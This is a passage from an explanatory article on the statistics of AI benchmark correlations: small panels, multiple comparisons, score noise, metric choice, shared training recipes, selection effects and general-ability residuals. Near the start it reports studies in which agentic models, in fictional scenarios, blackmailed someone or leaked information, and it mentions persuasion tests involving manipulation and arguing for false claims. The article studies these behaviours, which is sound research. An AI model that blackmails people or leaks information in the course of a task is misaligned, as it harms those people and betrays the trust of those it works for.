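Unlike the −0.64, this early correlation of 0.85 was well above the threshold for significance, which is 0.67 for nine models. Its confidence interval runs from 0.43 to 0.97. These calculations assume that the models are a random sample of all the models one wants to know about, but researchers start with the models they have access to, and the next eleven may be of a different kind. Wang and colleagues also replaced the developers' own MMLU figures with new measurements during the project, which may explain some of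 the fall in the correlation.

The second correlation looked like a trade-off between ability and good behaviour. Wang and colleagues placed models in fictional scenarios where an agent could blackmail someone or leak information, and measured how often each model did neither. They compared this with the model's average standardised score on MMLU and GPQA. Across 21 models the correlation was −0.44, so models with higher scores tended to blackmail or leak more often. This would barely pass the ordinary significance test, but the bootstrap interval ran from −0.85 to +0.09.

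They then added models in two stages. The correlation was +0.54 among the first six new models and +0.01 among the next 13. Across all 40 models, it was −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to +0.22.

The data don't establish that the relation weakened or that it no longer applies to newer models. In the audit's main calculation, the correlation rose by 0.27, but the interval for that change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, so the true correlation may not have changed at all. Before the second stage, Wang and colleagues predicted that the 40-model estimate would fall between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The estimate fell in that range, but its interval included −0.44. These results suggest that the original trade-off was never well established and that 40 models have not settled whether it exists.

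### One trade-off among 45 pairs

The significance thresholds above apply when a researcher tests one pair of abilities, chosen in advance. Most benchmark studies measure many abilities. Ten measures form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so if all ten are unrelated, 45 × 0.05 = 2.25 pairs will pass the 5% test on average. About half of these will be negative, so a researcher who tests every pair can expect to find about one significant trade-off by chance alone.

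The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For 45 pairs, this raises the correlation needed from 0.63 to about 0.87 with ten models, and from 0.47 to about 0.70 with 18. With more models, weaker correlations can pass the corrected threshold. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) compared 79 models and checked its power against a threshold corrected for 63 tests. A correlation of about 0.37 would pass that threshold, but the paper warns that its panel cannot resolve some of the smaller associations.

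Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, show how much correcting for multiple comparisons can change a result. They ran nine tests of persuasiveness on 15 models and tried 18 ways of grouping the tests to explain why their rankings disagreed. One grouping separated honest persuasion from manipulation (p = 0.036), and another went by what the listener stood to lose (p = 0.021). Either would have looked significant on its own. After a correction for all 18 groupings, the p-values rose to 0.39 and 0.23.

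No formula can correct for tests that a researcher ran but did not mention, or for a researcher who checks the correlation after each new model and stops once it looks interesting. Wang and colleagues call all their analyses exploratory because they planned each stage after seeing the previous one's results.

### Noise in each model's score

So far the arithmetic has taken each score at face value. In practice, a model that answers a different set of questions, or the same set again, will get a slightly different score. If this noise is independent between two benchmarks, it pulls the correlation towards zero:

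observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability here is the expected correlation between two equally long versions of the same test, so a test without noise has a reliability of 1. This noise can hide a real trade-off as easily as a real synergy.

In the audit, noise from the choice of questions was small for most benchmarks. R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had reliabilities of 0.99 and 0.96, so correcting for noise would barely change their correlation. The blackmail and leaking test was less reliable, at 0.70, because models that behaved well in one scenario did not always behave well in the other. Correcting for this would strengthen the correlation of −0.44 to about −0.53, but the interval would widen in proportion, so the correction can't make up for missing models.

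These figures cover only variation between questions. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark, so they could not tell how much a second run would have differed. Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated a fifth of their items. For most of their tests, the two runs ranked the models similarly, but the correlation between runs was only 0.43 for a test in which a model argues for a wrong answer in a debate. When they removed a limit on message length, that test's new ranking had a correlation of just 0.21 with the original.

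Noise matters most when models have similar scores, as the leading models often do. Perlitz and colleagues found that results from different benchmarks agreed less for models with neighbouring ranks than for models drawn from the whole range. A study of five frontier models has few data points, and the gaps between them may be no bigger than the errors in the scores.

### The choice of score

A benchmark usually offers several scores, and they need not tell the same story. R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that it catches):

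F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that answers "unsafe" every time would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, the share of records that really are unsafe. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690, although it can't tell safe records from unsafe ones. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored had a lower F1. The model with the highest specificity, o3-mini, correctly cleared 97% of the benign records, but its F1 was 0.702, barely higher than the program's.

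The choice of score made little difference to the supposed trade-off with AgentHarm. Across the 18 models, the correlation with AgentHarm was +0.02 for specificity, −0.05 for recall, −0.09 for the average of the two and −0.29 for F1. None of these is significant, though the interval around −0.29 reaches down to −0.67.

Elsewhere in the audit, the choice of metric reversed the sign of the correlation. After adjustment for general knowledge, R-Judge specificity had a correlation of +0.41 with good behaviour in the blackmail and leaking scenarios, while recall had a correlation of −0.46. Both used the same models and records, but specificity measures how often a model correctly judges behaviour to be safe, and recall measures how often it detects unsafe behaviour. Neither correlation is significant with 18 models, but a researcher who had computed only one might have reported a synergy or a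 trade-off, depending on the metric.

How a score treats refusals can have the same effect. In one of Dementaviciute and colleagues' persuasion tests, the model must argue for a false claim. GPT-5.6-Sol instead corrected the claim in 64% of its attempts, and the test counted these as failures to persuade. With this scoring, the test's ranking of models had an average correlation of −0.26 with the rankings from the other reliable tests, as if models good at honest persuasion were bad at deception. When the researchers counted only the attempts in which a model did as asked, the average correlation was +0.38.

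## How do shared training and selection create or hide a trade-off?

Developers build whole families of models from common parts. They also tend to release, and researchers tend to test, models that do well overall. Released models are therefore not the separate, random draws from a larger population that the calculations for small panels assumed. Either the shared parts or the selection can make unrelated abilities appear to trade off, and differences between developers' budgets can hide a real trade-off.

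### Ten models, three recipes

A developer that releases four models in a year rarely makes separate decisions for each. The models usually share much of their training data, and often a base model. The same reward models or human raters grade their answers, and the developer uses the same written policy on which requests to refuse. If the policy is strict, all four models will tend to refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. A panel of ten models from three such developers therefore has ten pairs of scores but perhaps only three independent choices about how cautious to be. The training recipe is a confounder because it affects both scores.

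Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, describe the problem in the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public table of scores for downloadable models. Many entries are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Counting them as independent makes an analysis look more precise than it is and gives the largest families too much weight. Across more than 4,000 entries, a model's contributor explained about 9% of the variation that matters for rankings, more than architecture or deployment type did. That 9% also includes differences in documentation and in how people submitted their models, so it is not purely an effect of training.

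Survey statisticians have a formula for how many independent cases a clustered sample is worth:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

Here n is the number of models, m is the number in each family, and r is the correlation between the scores of two models from the same family. The effective n equals n when r is 0 and falls to n/m, the number of families, when r is 1. With 32 models in families of four and r = 0.8, the effective n is 32/3.4, or about nine.

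The formula is exact for an average score. For a correlation between two unrelated abilities, r should be the product of the two abilities' within-family correlations. If both are 0.8, the product is 0.64, and the 32 models count as about 11 independent ones. A correlation of 0.35 is significant at the 5% level with 32 independent models, but with 11 it would have to reach 0.60. A researcher who treats the 32 models as independent will therefore find a significant correlation between two unrelated abilities more than a quarter of the time, instead of 5%.

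Biologists face the same difficulty when they compare species. Felsenstein's *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985) gives an example with 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives, whose traits had changed at random. An ordinary regression across all 40 found a significant slope, although there was none within either group. The groups had different averages, and a straight line always fits two points. Felsenstein calculated that the data contained "more nearly 3 than 40" independent points. Using ranks barely helped, and picking species at random wouldn't help either, because every sample would still come from the same two groups.

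Relatedness can also produce false Pareto frontiers. Researchers use Pareto task inference, a method implemented in the software package *ParTIpy*, to look for trade-offs in measurements such as the beak shapes of Darwin's finches. The method fits a figure with one corner per task, such as a triangle for three tasks, and a good fit suggests that evolution had to compromise between the tasks. Sun and Zhang argued in *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference* (2021) that the method often finds such figures where no compromise shaped the data, partly because related organisms cluster together. The method's developers reject this criticism and have since proposed a correction for shared ancestry.

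### A slope that reverses within each developer

In this invented panel, three developers have each released a small, a medium and a large model. The scores are percentages, listed from the smallest model to the largest.

| Developer | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50, 54, 58 | 80, 84, 88 |
| Q | 64, 68, 72 | 62, 66, 70 |
| R | 78, 82, 86 | 56, 60, 64 |

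Across the nine models, the correlation is −0.80, which would be significant if the models were independent (the threshold for nine is ±0.67). But within each developer it is +1, because every larger model is better at both capabilities. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. The negative correlation comes entirely from differences between the three developers' averages, whose own correlation of −0.96 is not significant with only three points.

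Both slopes describe the panel correctly, but they are useful for different decisions. If Q adopted R's stricter policy, its next model might well refuse more requests of both kinds, as the slope between developers suggests. If Q kept its policy and trained a larger model, the slope within developers would be the better guide. The negative correlation across all nine models is therefore no reason for Q to think a safer model must be less useful. Real refusal data also cluster by developer, though less neatly.

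### Copying between developers

Models from different developers can also be related. In distillation, a developer trains one model on answers that another model wrote. The student can pick up the teacher's habits, such as what it refuses, along with its knowledge. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 write training answers for base models from Meta, Alibaba and Google (*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, 2025). A panel of the resulting models would list three developers, even though all the models learned from GPT-4.

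Shared datasets have a similar effect. Developers who train on the same public collection of preferences, such as the one that *Beyond the Safety Bundle* audited, adopt the judgements it contains about which answers are harmful. A panel therefore has at most as many independent training recipes as developers, and may have far fewer.

Ancestry is also hard to establish. The Open LLM Leaderboard lists each model's base, but Jin and colleagues found that the listed base was usually a retrained version of an earlier model. They had to infer the original from names, architectures and parameter counts, and succeeded for 3,360 of 4,576 models. Architecture alone is a poor clue, because many developers use the Llama design without starting from Llama's weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. For closed models, outsiders can't inspect the weights.

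### How choosing the best models creates a trade-off

Selection can produce a negative correlation even if no two models share a training recipe. Suppose that abilities A and B are independent across all the models developers train, and that each follows a standard normal distribution. If developers release only the top 10% of models by the sum of A and B, the correlation between the two abilities among released models is about −0.71.

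To derive this, let S = A + B be a model's total and D = A − B its balance between the two abilities. Expanding the variances gives

Var(S) − Var(D) = 4 Cov(A, B)

Var(S) + Var(D) = 2 Var(A) + 2 Var(B)

As long as A and B have equal variances, dividing the first line by the second gives their correlation:

r = [Var(S) − Var(D)] / [Var(S) + Var(D)]

So the abilities trade off across a panel when its models differ more in balance than in total. Among all trained models, both variances are 2, so r is 0. Selection by the total reduces the variance of the released models' totals but not of their balance, because S and D are independent when A and B are independent normal variables with the same variance.

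It remains to find how much the variance of S shrinks. The cutoff for the top 10% of a normal distribution is c = 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and the average above the cutoff is λ = 1.755. The variance above the cutoff is a fraction

1 + cλ − λ² ≈ 0.169

of the original. The variance of S therefore falls from 2 to 0.338, and

r = (0.338 − 2) / (0.338 + 2) ≈ −0.71

The same method gives the result for other degrees of selection, and for abilities that are positively correlated to begin with:

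| Share of models released | Correlation if the abilities are independent | Correlation if it was +0.5 before selection |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | +0.50 |
| Top half | −0.47 | +0.04 |
| Top quarter | −0.61 | −0.16 |
| Top 10% | −0.71 | −0.33 |
| Top 1% | −0.82 | −0.55 |

Even discarding the worse half of the models produces a moderate apparent trade-off between unrelated abilities. Amin found a correlation of +0.72 between coding and science scores. Among the top 10% of models, a correlation of that size would shrink to about +0.02.

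This effect is known as Berkson's paradox. A model weak in A can reach the top 10% only if it is strong in B, so among the released models weakness in one predicts strength in the other. Improving A in any one of these models would not make B worse. Testing more released models would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the −0.71.

The slope depends on the release rule. If A and B are independent and developers set a separate minimum for each, A and B remain independent among the models that pass. The trade-off appears when strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other. A researcher applies this kind of rule by picking the ten models with the highest average on a leaderboard. Few developers publish their release rules, so −0.71 illustrates the effect and does not estimate it for any real panel.

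People also decide which models to make. In a 2025 blog post with the same title as their paper, Jin and colleagues note that leaderboard users favour Alibaba's Qwen models, probably because further training improves them so visibly. Base models that improve less with further training will have fewer descendants in the data.

### How unequal budgets hide a trade-off

The opposite error is to miss a trade-off between two abilities that do compete for the same resources. Biologists often found that individual animals were above average in two traits, such as the size and number of their offspring, even though they had expected animals that put more into one to have less left for the other. *Acquisition and Allocation of Resources* (van Noordwijk and de Jong, 1986) explains that this can happen because an animal first acquires food and then divides it between the traits. If animals differ a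 lot in how much they acquire and only a little in how they divide it, the well-fed ones will do better on both traits.

Developers also divide budgets of computation, training examples or staff time. In the next invented panel, each unit of budget raises either ability A or ability B by one point. Two developers have 100 units each and two have 300. In each pair, one developer devotes 60% of its budget to A and the other devotes 40%.

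| Budget | Spent on A | Ability A | Ability B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| 300 | 60% | 180 | 120 |
| 300 | 40% | 120 | 180 |

At either budget, each additional point on A means exactly one point less on B. Across all four models, however, the correlation between A and B is +0.67. A researcher who saw only the scores would conclude that the abilities support each other.

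The formula from the previous section shows when this happens. The total S is now the budget. Suppose that developers spend half of it on A on average, with a standard deviation of σₚ in the share, and that the share is unrelated to the size of the budget. If budgets have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

Var(S) = σ²

Var(D) = 4σₚ²(μ² + σ²)

The trade-off appears as a negative correlation only if Var(D) exceeds Var(S). If σₚ is 10 percentage points, the correlation is positive whenever the budgets' standard deviation exceeds about 20% of their mean. Budgets vary far more than that in panels that mix small downloadable models with frontier ones.

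Hardy and colleagues link about 40% of the variation in leaderboard scores to model size, a rough stand-in for budget. When they modelled size and post-training separately, they found that improvement with scale on one benchmark could accompany worse performance on another.

This argument needs to be tested, because otherwise anyone who believes in a trade-off could dismiss every positive correlation by pointing to unequal budgets. One test is to compare models with similar budgets and see whether the correlation turns negative, but selection can distort the result. The leading developers have similar budgets, so a real trade-off should be easier to see among their models than in a mixed panel. However, picking models by their total performance would also produce a negative slope even if the abilities did not compete. When two abilities rise together across all models but are negatively correlated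 among the best ones, either a real trade-off or selection could be the explanation. A developer who shifts a fixed budget towards one ability will see the other fall if the trade-off is real, but not if selection alone produced the negative slope.

### Four base models or six

Jin and colleagues tried to separate ancestry from the relations between abilities by grouping the leaderboard's models according to their base model. Their data covered six benchmarks:

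- IFEval: following instructions about the form of an answer.
- BBH: a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks.
- MATH Level 5: hard competition mathematics.
- GPQA: graduate-level science.
- MUSR: reasoning over long stories.
- MMLU-Pro: a harder version of the academic test MMLU.

One study took the eight most common base models and, for each, found the main directions in which its descendants' scores varied. These directions were nearly the same for five of the base models but noticeably different for Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, so pooling all the models would have mixed several patterns together.

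Next they assumed that a few hidden abilities determine the six scores by the same linear formula for every base model. They also assumed that the abilities form a hierarchy, where changing an earlier ability can affect a later one but not the reverse. Their algorithm first looks for statistically independent sources of variation among each base model's descendants. It then searches for one set of hidden abilities that fits all the base models.

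The fit was best with two base models from Alibaba (Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-7B) and two from Meta (Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3-8B). The first hidden ability corresponded to scores on BBH and MMLU-Pro, and Jin and colleagues interpret it as general reasoning. The second corresponded to scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and the third to scores on MATH. The estimated effect of general reasoning on instruction following was positive for all four base models.

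In an appendix, they added two more base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, whose descendants varied in roughly the same directions as those of the original four. The second and third abilities barely changed. But the first, originally general reasoning, became "some sort of tradeoff between general reasoning and specialized capabilities", meaning instruction following and mathematics. The blog post describes it more narrowly, as a trade-off between reasoning and instruction following.

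The new groups had only 65 and 94 models, while each of the original four had more than 150. However, the ambiguity was already in the original data. For the base models, Jin and colleagues found one source of variation that combined BBH and MMLU-Pro, and another that contrasted these two benchmarks with IFEval and MATH. The algorithm could take either as its first ability with about the same error, and Jin and colleagues say it is hard to argue that one choice makes more sense than the other.

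The first two hidden abilities also span roughly the same space in both analyses, much as models can be described either by their scores on A and B or by the sum and difference of those scores. The difference gives A and B opposite signs by construction, so a factor like this shows that models differ in what they are relatively good at, not that improving one ability harms the other.

Training experiments give more direct evidence. Jin and colleagues trained four base models on about 500 of IFEval's own prompts, using the answers that GPT-4 had written. These are the scores before and after, in percent:

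| Base model | IFEval | BBH | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 → 50 | 46 → 49 | 33 → 33 | 33 → 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 50 | 54 → 55 | 44 → 44 | 32 → 33 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 → 55 | 61 → 63 | 53 → 52 | 40 → 36 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 → 63 | 53 → 52 | 41 → 40 | 36 → 33 |

The gains on IFEval probably overstate the improvement in instruction following, since the training used the benchmark's own prompts. Scores on the two reasoning benchmarks hardly changed, and BBH rose in three of the four models. This is evidence against a strong trade-off between reasoning and instruction following, at least for such a small amount of training. GPQA scores fell by three or four points in two models, but the benchmark has only a few hundred questions, so those drops could be noise.

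Heavier post-training may cause larger losses in some capabilities. The leaderboard's instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B, excluding those specialised for mathematics, averaged 82% on IFEval, compared with 36% for the base model. They scored 8 points lower on GPQA and 4 points lower on MMLU-Pro, but 3 points higher on BBH and 26 points higher on MATH. They had received far more than instruction training, so we can't tell from this comparison which part of their training lowered the GPQA scores.

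Jin and colleagues also removed every model whose average score was below its base model's, which is a form of selection. The broad pattern remained, but the causal model fitted less well. The estimated effect of reasoning on instruction following fell from 2.76 to 0.59 for Llama-3-8B and from 1.70 to −0.18 for Qwen2.5-14B, while it rose somewhat for the other two base models. Selecting on average score could explain the two falls but not the two rises. Filtering also changed the first hidden ability, giving more weight to GPQA and MUSR, so the estimates from before and after filtering are not strictly comparable.

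### What controls can and cannot fix

The simplest control for a shared recipe is to compare models within a family. A researcher subtracts the family's average from each score and correlates what is left:

x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ and y′ᵢⱼ = yᵢⱼ − ȳⱼ, for model i in family j

This removes anything that all members of the family share, such as a refusal policy. In the panel of developers P, Q and R, it changes the correlation from −0.80 to +1. Felsenstein's method for comparing species uses the same idea, starting with the differences between closest relatives and working down the family tree to get n − 1 independent comparisons from n species. But it requires a known tree, and AI models can have several parents through merging and distillation.

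Comparing models within a family doesn't control for differences between those models. A developer's later models usually have larger budgets and newer data, so both abilities may rise even if there is a trade-off between them. The extra resources of the larger models could hide a real trade-off for each of P, Q and R. A family with only one model can't be used in this comparison, and the slope within one family may not hold in another.

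Leaving out one developer at a time shows whether a result depends on a single company. In Wang and colleagues' audit, removing either Meta's or OpenAI's models moved the correlation far from zero, so the result did depend on individual companies. But a correlation can pass this check and still be misleading. In the invented panel, the correlation is −0.30 without developer P, −0.88 without Q, and −0.71 without R. All three are negative, even though the slope within each developer is positive. Removing a developer's models also does not remove its influence if other developers have distilled them.

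A multilevel model estimates the two slopes together:

yᵢⱼ = α + β_W(xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ) + β_B x̄ⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here β_W is the slope within families, β_B is the slope between families, uⱼ is any other effect specific to family j, and eᵢⱼ is the remaining error. For P, Q and R, β_W is +1 and β_B is −0.86. Estimating the two slopes separately prevents us from mistaking a difference between companies for a law about models.

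But a formula cannot add families to the data. With three developers, β_B is estimated from three points, and the data provide almost no information about how much uⱼ varies. Even with the leaderboard's large sample, Hardy and colleagues could not determine all the components of the most flexible version of one of their models. The method also cannot account for unrecorded ancestry or a policy change that only one company made. Biologists have the same problem with traits that evolved once. *Evolutionary Sample Size and Consilience in Phylogenetic Comparative Analysis* points out that hair and mammary glands each appeared only once in mammals, yet a widely used method that accounts for ancestry still indicates that they evolved together.

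Multilevel models can also show when an average slope is a poor guide to individual families. Hardy and colleagues estimated how benchmark scores rise with model size and let the slope vary between groups of models. They define the reliability of the overall slope β as

β² / (β² + variance of the slopes between groups)

The reliability was 0.53 for raw scores, so the standard deviation of the slopes across groups was about 94% of the average slope. A researcher who knew only the average would often be badly wrong about how a particular group responds to size. The reliability was 0.97 for an estimate of general ability.

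None of these controls corrects for selection, because the models that would reveal it are missing from the panel. Adjusting for a model's total score makes the problem worse, because if two models have the same A + B, the one that is better at A must be worse at B. The same problem arises whenever researchers subtract general ability. Outsiders can reduce the bias by choosing models by release date or developer instead of by average score. Developers can reduce it further because they have the scores of versions they trained but chose not to release.

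## What is left when general ability is subtracted?

Models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reasoning and other abilities, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. One of the benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

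Few pairs of abilities look like trade-offs in the raw scores. To find out what a model is unusually good or bad at, researchers first subtract its general ability and then study what remains. Negative relations between abilities are common in the remainder, but the subtraction itself creates many of them.

### One score from many

The usual way to extract a general score is principal component analysis. The researcher first standardises each benchmark, so that scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across models. The first principal component is a weighted sum of the standardised scores z,

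c = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ, with w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ² = 1

using the weights that make c vary as much as possible between models. If every pair of the k benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the weights are all equal, and the component accounts for this share of the total variance:

[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 entries from a July 2026 leaderboard. Each entry was a model at a particular reasoning setting, with scores on 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. For that average, the formula gives the first component 81% of the variance, and its actual share was 79.4%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method on 156 models and ten benchmarks, and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance.

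A dominant first component therefore summarizes the positive correlations without revealing their cause. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, borrows from research on human intelligence the distinction between a general factor that only summarizes test scores and a single capacity that produces them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor on the Open LLM Leaderboard is largely a proxy for model size.

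The Epoch Capabilities Index extracts a general score in a way that copes with missing results, since few models have taken every test. For model m and benchmark b it fits

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Its units are arbitrary: Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

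A model's residual on a benchmark is its actual score minus its predicted score. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models tended to beat their predictions on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. Several fell short on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better there than predicted. Ho and colleagues called this weak evidence that the two developers were optimising for different things.

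### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* is named after a contrast of the same kind. Epoch AI took the scores behind its index, keeping only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight results. It filled in each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models, then ran a principal component analysis.

The first component accounted for about half of the variance, and all its weights were positive. The second was much smaller. Compared with components from random data of the same shape, it was borderline significant. These were its largest weights:

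| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Visual physics puzzles | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

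The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The lowest five included both GPT-5, then a leading model, and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. A low score therefore means only that a model is good at hard mathematics relative to its overall ability. Filling in missing scores from similar models may also have widened the divide, because the models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models.

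Epoch AI used the result to compare two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and they rise together because developers pay to improve all of them. Epoch AI took the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, where it had not made a similar effort.

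This explanation doesn't require the two abilities to conflict. In the contingent world, work on coding neither helps nor harms mathematics. A developer with a fixed budget would still have to choose between them, but that is a recipe-bound trade-off that more money would relax.

### The pattern in 2026

Epoch AI now also publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model at 160, but less well on other things. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* reported that Claude models were still above their general level in software and below it in mathematics. The mathematics gap seemed to be closing, and was within one point for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

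Anthropic's next models did much better on FrontierMath Tier 4, one of the tests with a negative weight in the table. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, against about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% as recently as early 2026. That score may have come from the first version of the test, in which Epoch AI found errors in 40% of the Tier 4 problems, but correcting for the errors would raise it only to about 17%.

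Claude still leaned towards software after this jump. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a general score of 164 and a software score of 167. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a general score of 166 and scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (November 2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first on their test of professional work but judged it bad at software engineering.

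Evidence on vision is thinner. The results published with Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of tax work, include a chart-reading test on which Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra scored about 71%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46%, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 54%, also well below Opus 5.5.

So the difference in emphasis between the two developers has persisted in later models, at least for software. But Claude models went from failing nearly all of the hardest mathematics problems to solving most of them while remaining unusually strong at software. That is hard to reconcile with a strong trade-off between mathematics and software.

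### Why the contrasts are partly arithmetic

Suppose one model scores 90 on coding and 80 on mathematics, and another scores 50 and 60. After subtracting each model's average, the first has residuals of +5 and −5, and the second has −5 and +5. The residuals are perfectly negatively correlated, although the first model is far better at both.

The same thing happens in a weaker form with more benchmarks. Let k benchmarks all have the same variance and the same correlation with one another, and let eⱼ be a model's score on benchmark j minus its average over all k. The residuals of every model add up to zero, so the variance of their sum is zero as well. If v is the variance of one residual and c is the covariance of two, then

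0 = kv + k(k − 1)c

and the correlation between any two residuals is

c / v = −1 / (k − 1)

The result is the same whether the benchmarks correlate at 0.9 or not at all. With two benchmarks the residuals correlate at −1, with three at −0.5 and with five at −0.25. With 39 they correlate at only −0.03, so a strong negative correlation between two residuals from a large set of benchmarks needs another explanation.

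Grouping the benchmarks brings the problem back at full strength, however many there are. If a of the k benchmarks test coding, then every model satisfies

a × (average coding residual) + (k − a) × (average residual on the rest) = 0

Subtracting each model's average score makes its remaining scores sum to zero, so the average remaining score on coding and the average on everything else have a correlation of exactly −1 across models. Models that look unusually good at coding will therefore look unusually bad at everything else, whatever their actual strengths.

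Principal components have a similar constraint. The weights v of the second component must be orthogonal to the weights w of the first:

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ = 0

If every w is positive, the v's can't all have the same sign. So every component after an all-positive first one will be positive for some benchmarks and negative for others, and someone can always describe it as "good at this, bad at that".

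Krakauer's analysis of 19 models shows how misleading the description can be. The first component had weights between 0.44 and 0.46 on all five benchmarks. The second, with 6.6% of the variance, had these:

- GSM8K (school-level word problems): +0.62
- HumanEval (short programming tasks): +0.34
- MMLU (academic knowledge): +0.04
- MATH (competition mathematics): −0.43
- GPQA (graduate-level science): −0.56

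Krakauer describes this component as a contrast between execution and reasoning. But two mathematics tests, one easier than the other, fall on opposite sides, and it is implausible that skill at easy problems harms skill at hard ones. The component may instead separate easier tests, where good models had little room left to improve, from harder ones.

The two most opposed benchmarks, GSM8K and GPQA, are also strongly correlated in the raw scores. The first two components have variances of about 4.5 and 0.33, and together they imply a correlation of

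4.5 × 0.45 × 0.45 − 0.33 × 0.62 × 0.56 ≈ 0.80

The other three components could change this only slightly. A model that did better on one of these tests almost always did better on the other.

The method does not determine in advance how large a second component is or how models cluster on it, so both can be informative. Epoch AI's second component separated Anthropic's models from OpenAI's. Chance would rarely produce that separation, but similarities in how each developer trains its models easily could. In Zhu's data, the second component was smaller than random data would produce. Even so, three factors predicted scores on benchmarks of paid work slightly better than a single average did, explaining 81% of the variance instead of 77%. That advantage held for linear prediction methods but reversed for methods based on decision trees, so there is probably a little structure beyond general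 ability.

One way to avoid the built-in negative correlation is to subtract the part of each score that can be predicted from something other than the scores, such as release date or model size. When Zhu did this with release date, the first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but it was still the only statistically significant factor. Kearns did it with model size, and by Zhu's account the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Among models of similar age or size, those that did better on one benchmark still tended to do better on others.

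### Equal totals and unequal skills

Comparing models with the same overall score has the same effect as subtracting that score. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (October 2024) compared GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks. They had GPT-4o write a step-by-step solution to each question and name the skill each step used. They then grouped questions that shared a skill into "slices", about 300 of which contained at least 100 questions.

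The three models' overall accuracies differed by only 0.4%, but Gemini was 18% more accurate than the average of the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. Moayeri and colleagues call such differences trade-offs.

Because the totals were nearly equal, the gains and losses had to offset each other. Three models with very different totals could have had skills just as uneven without showing these reversals.

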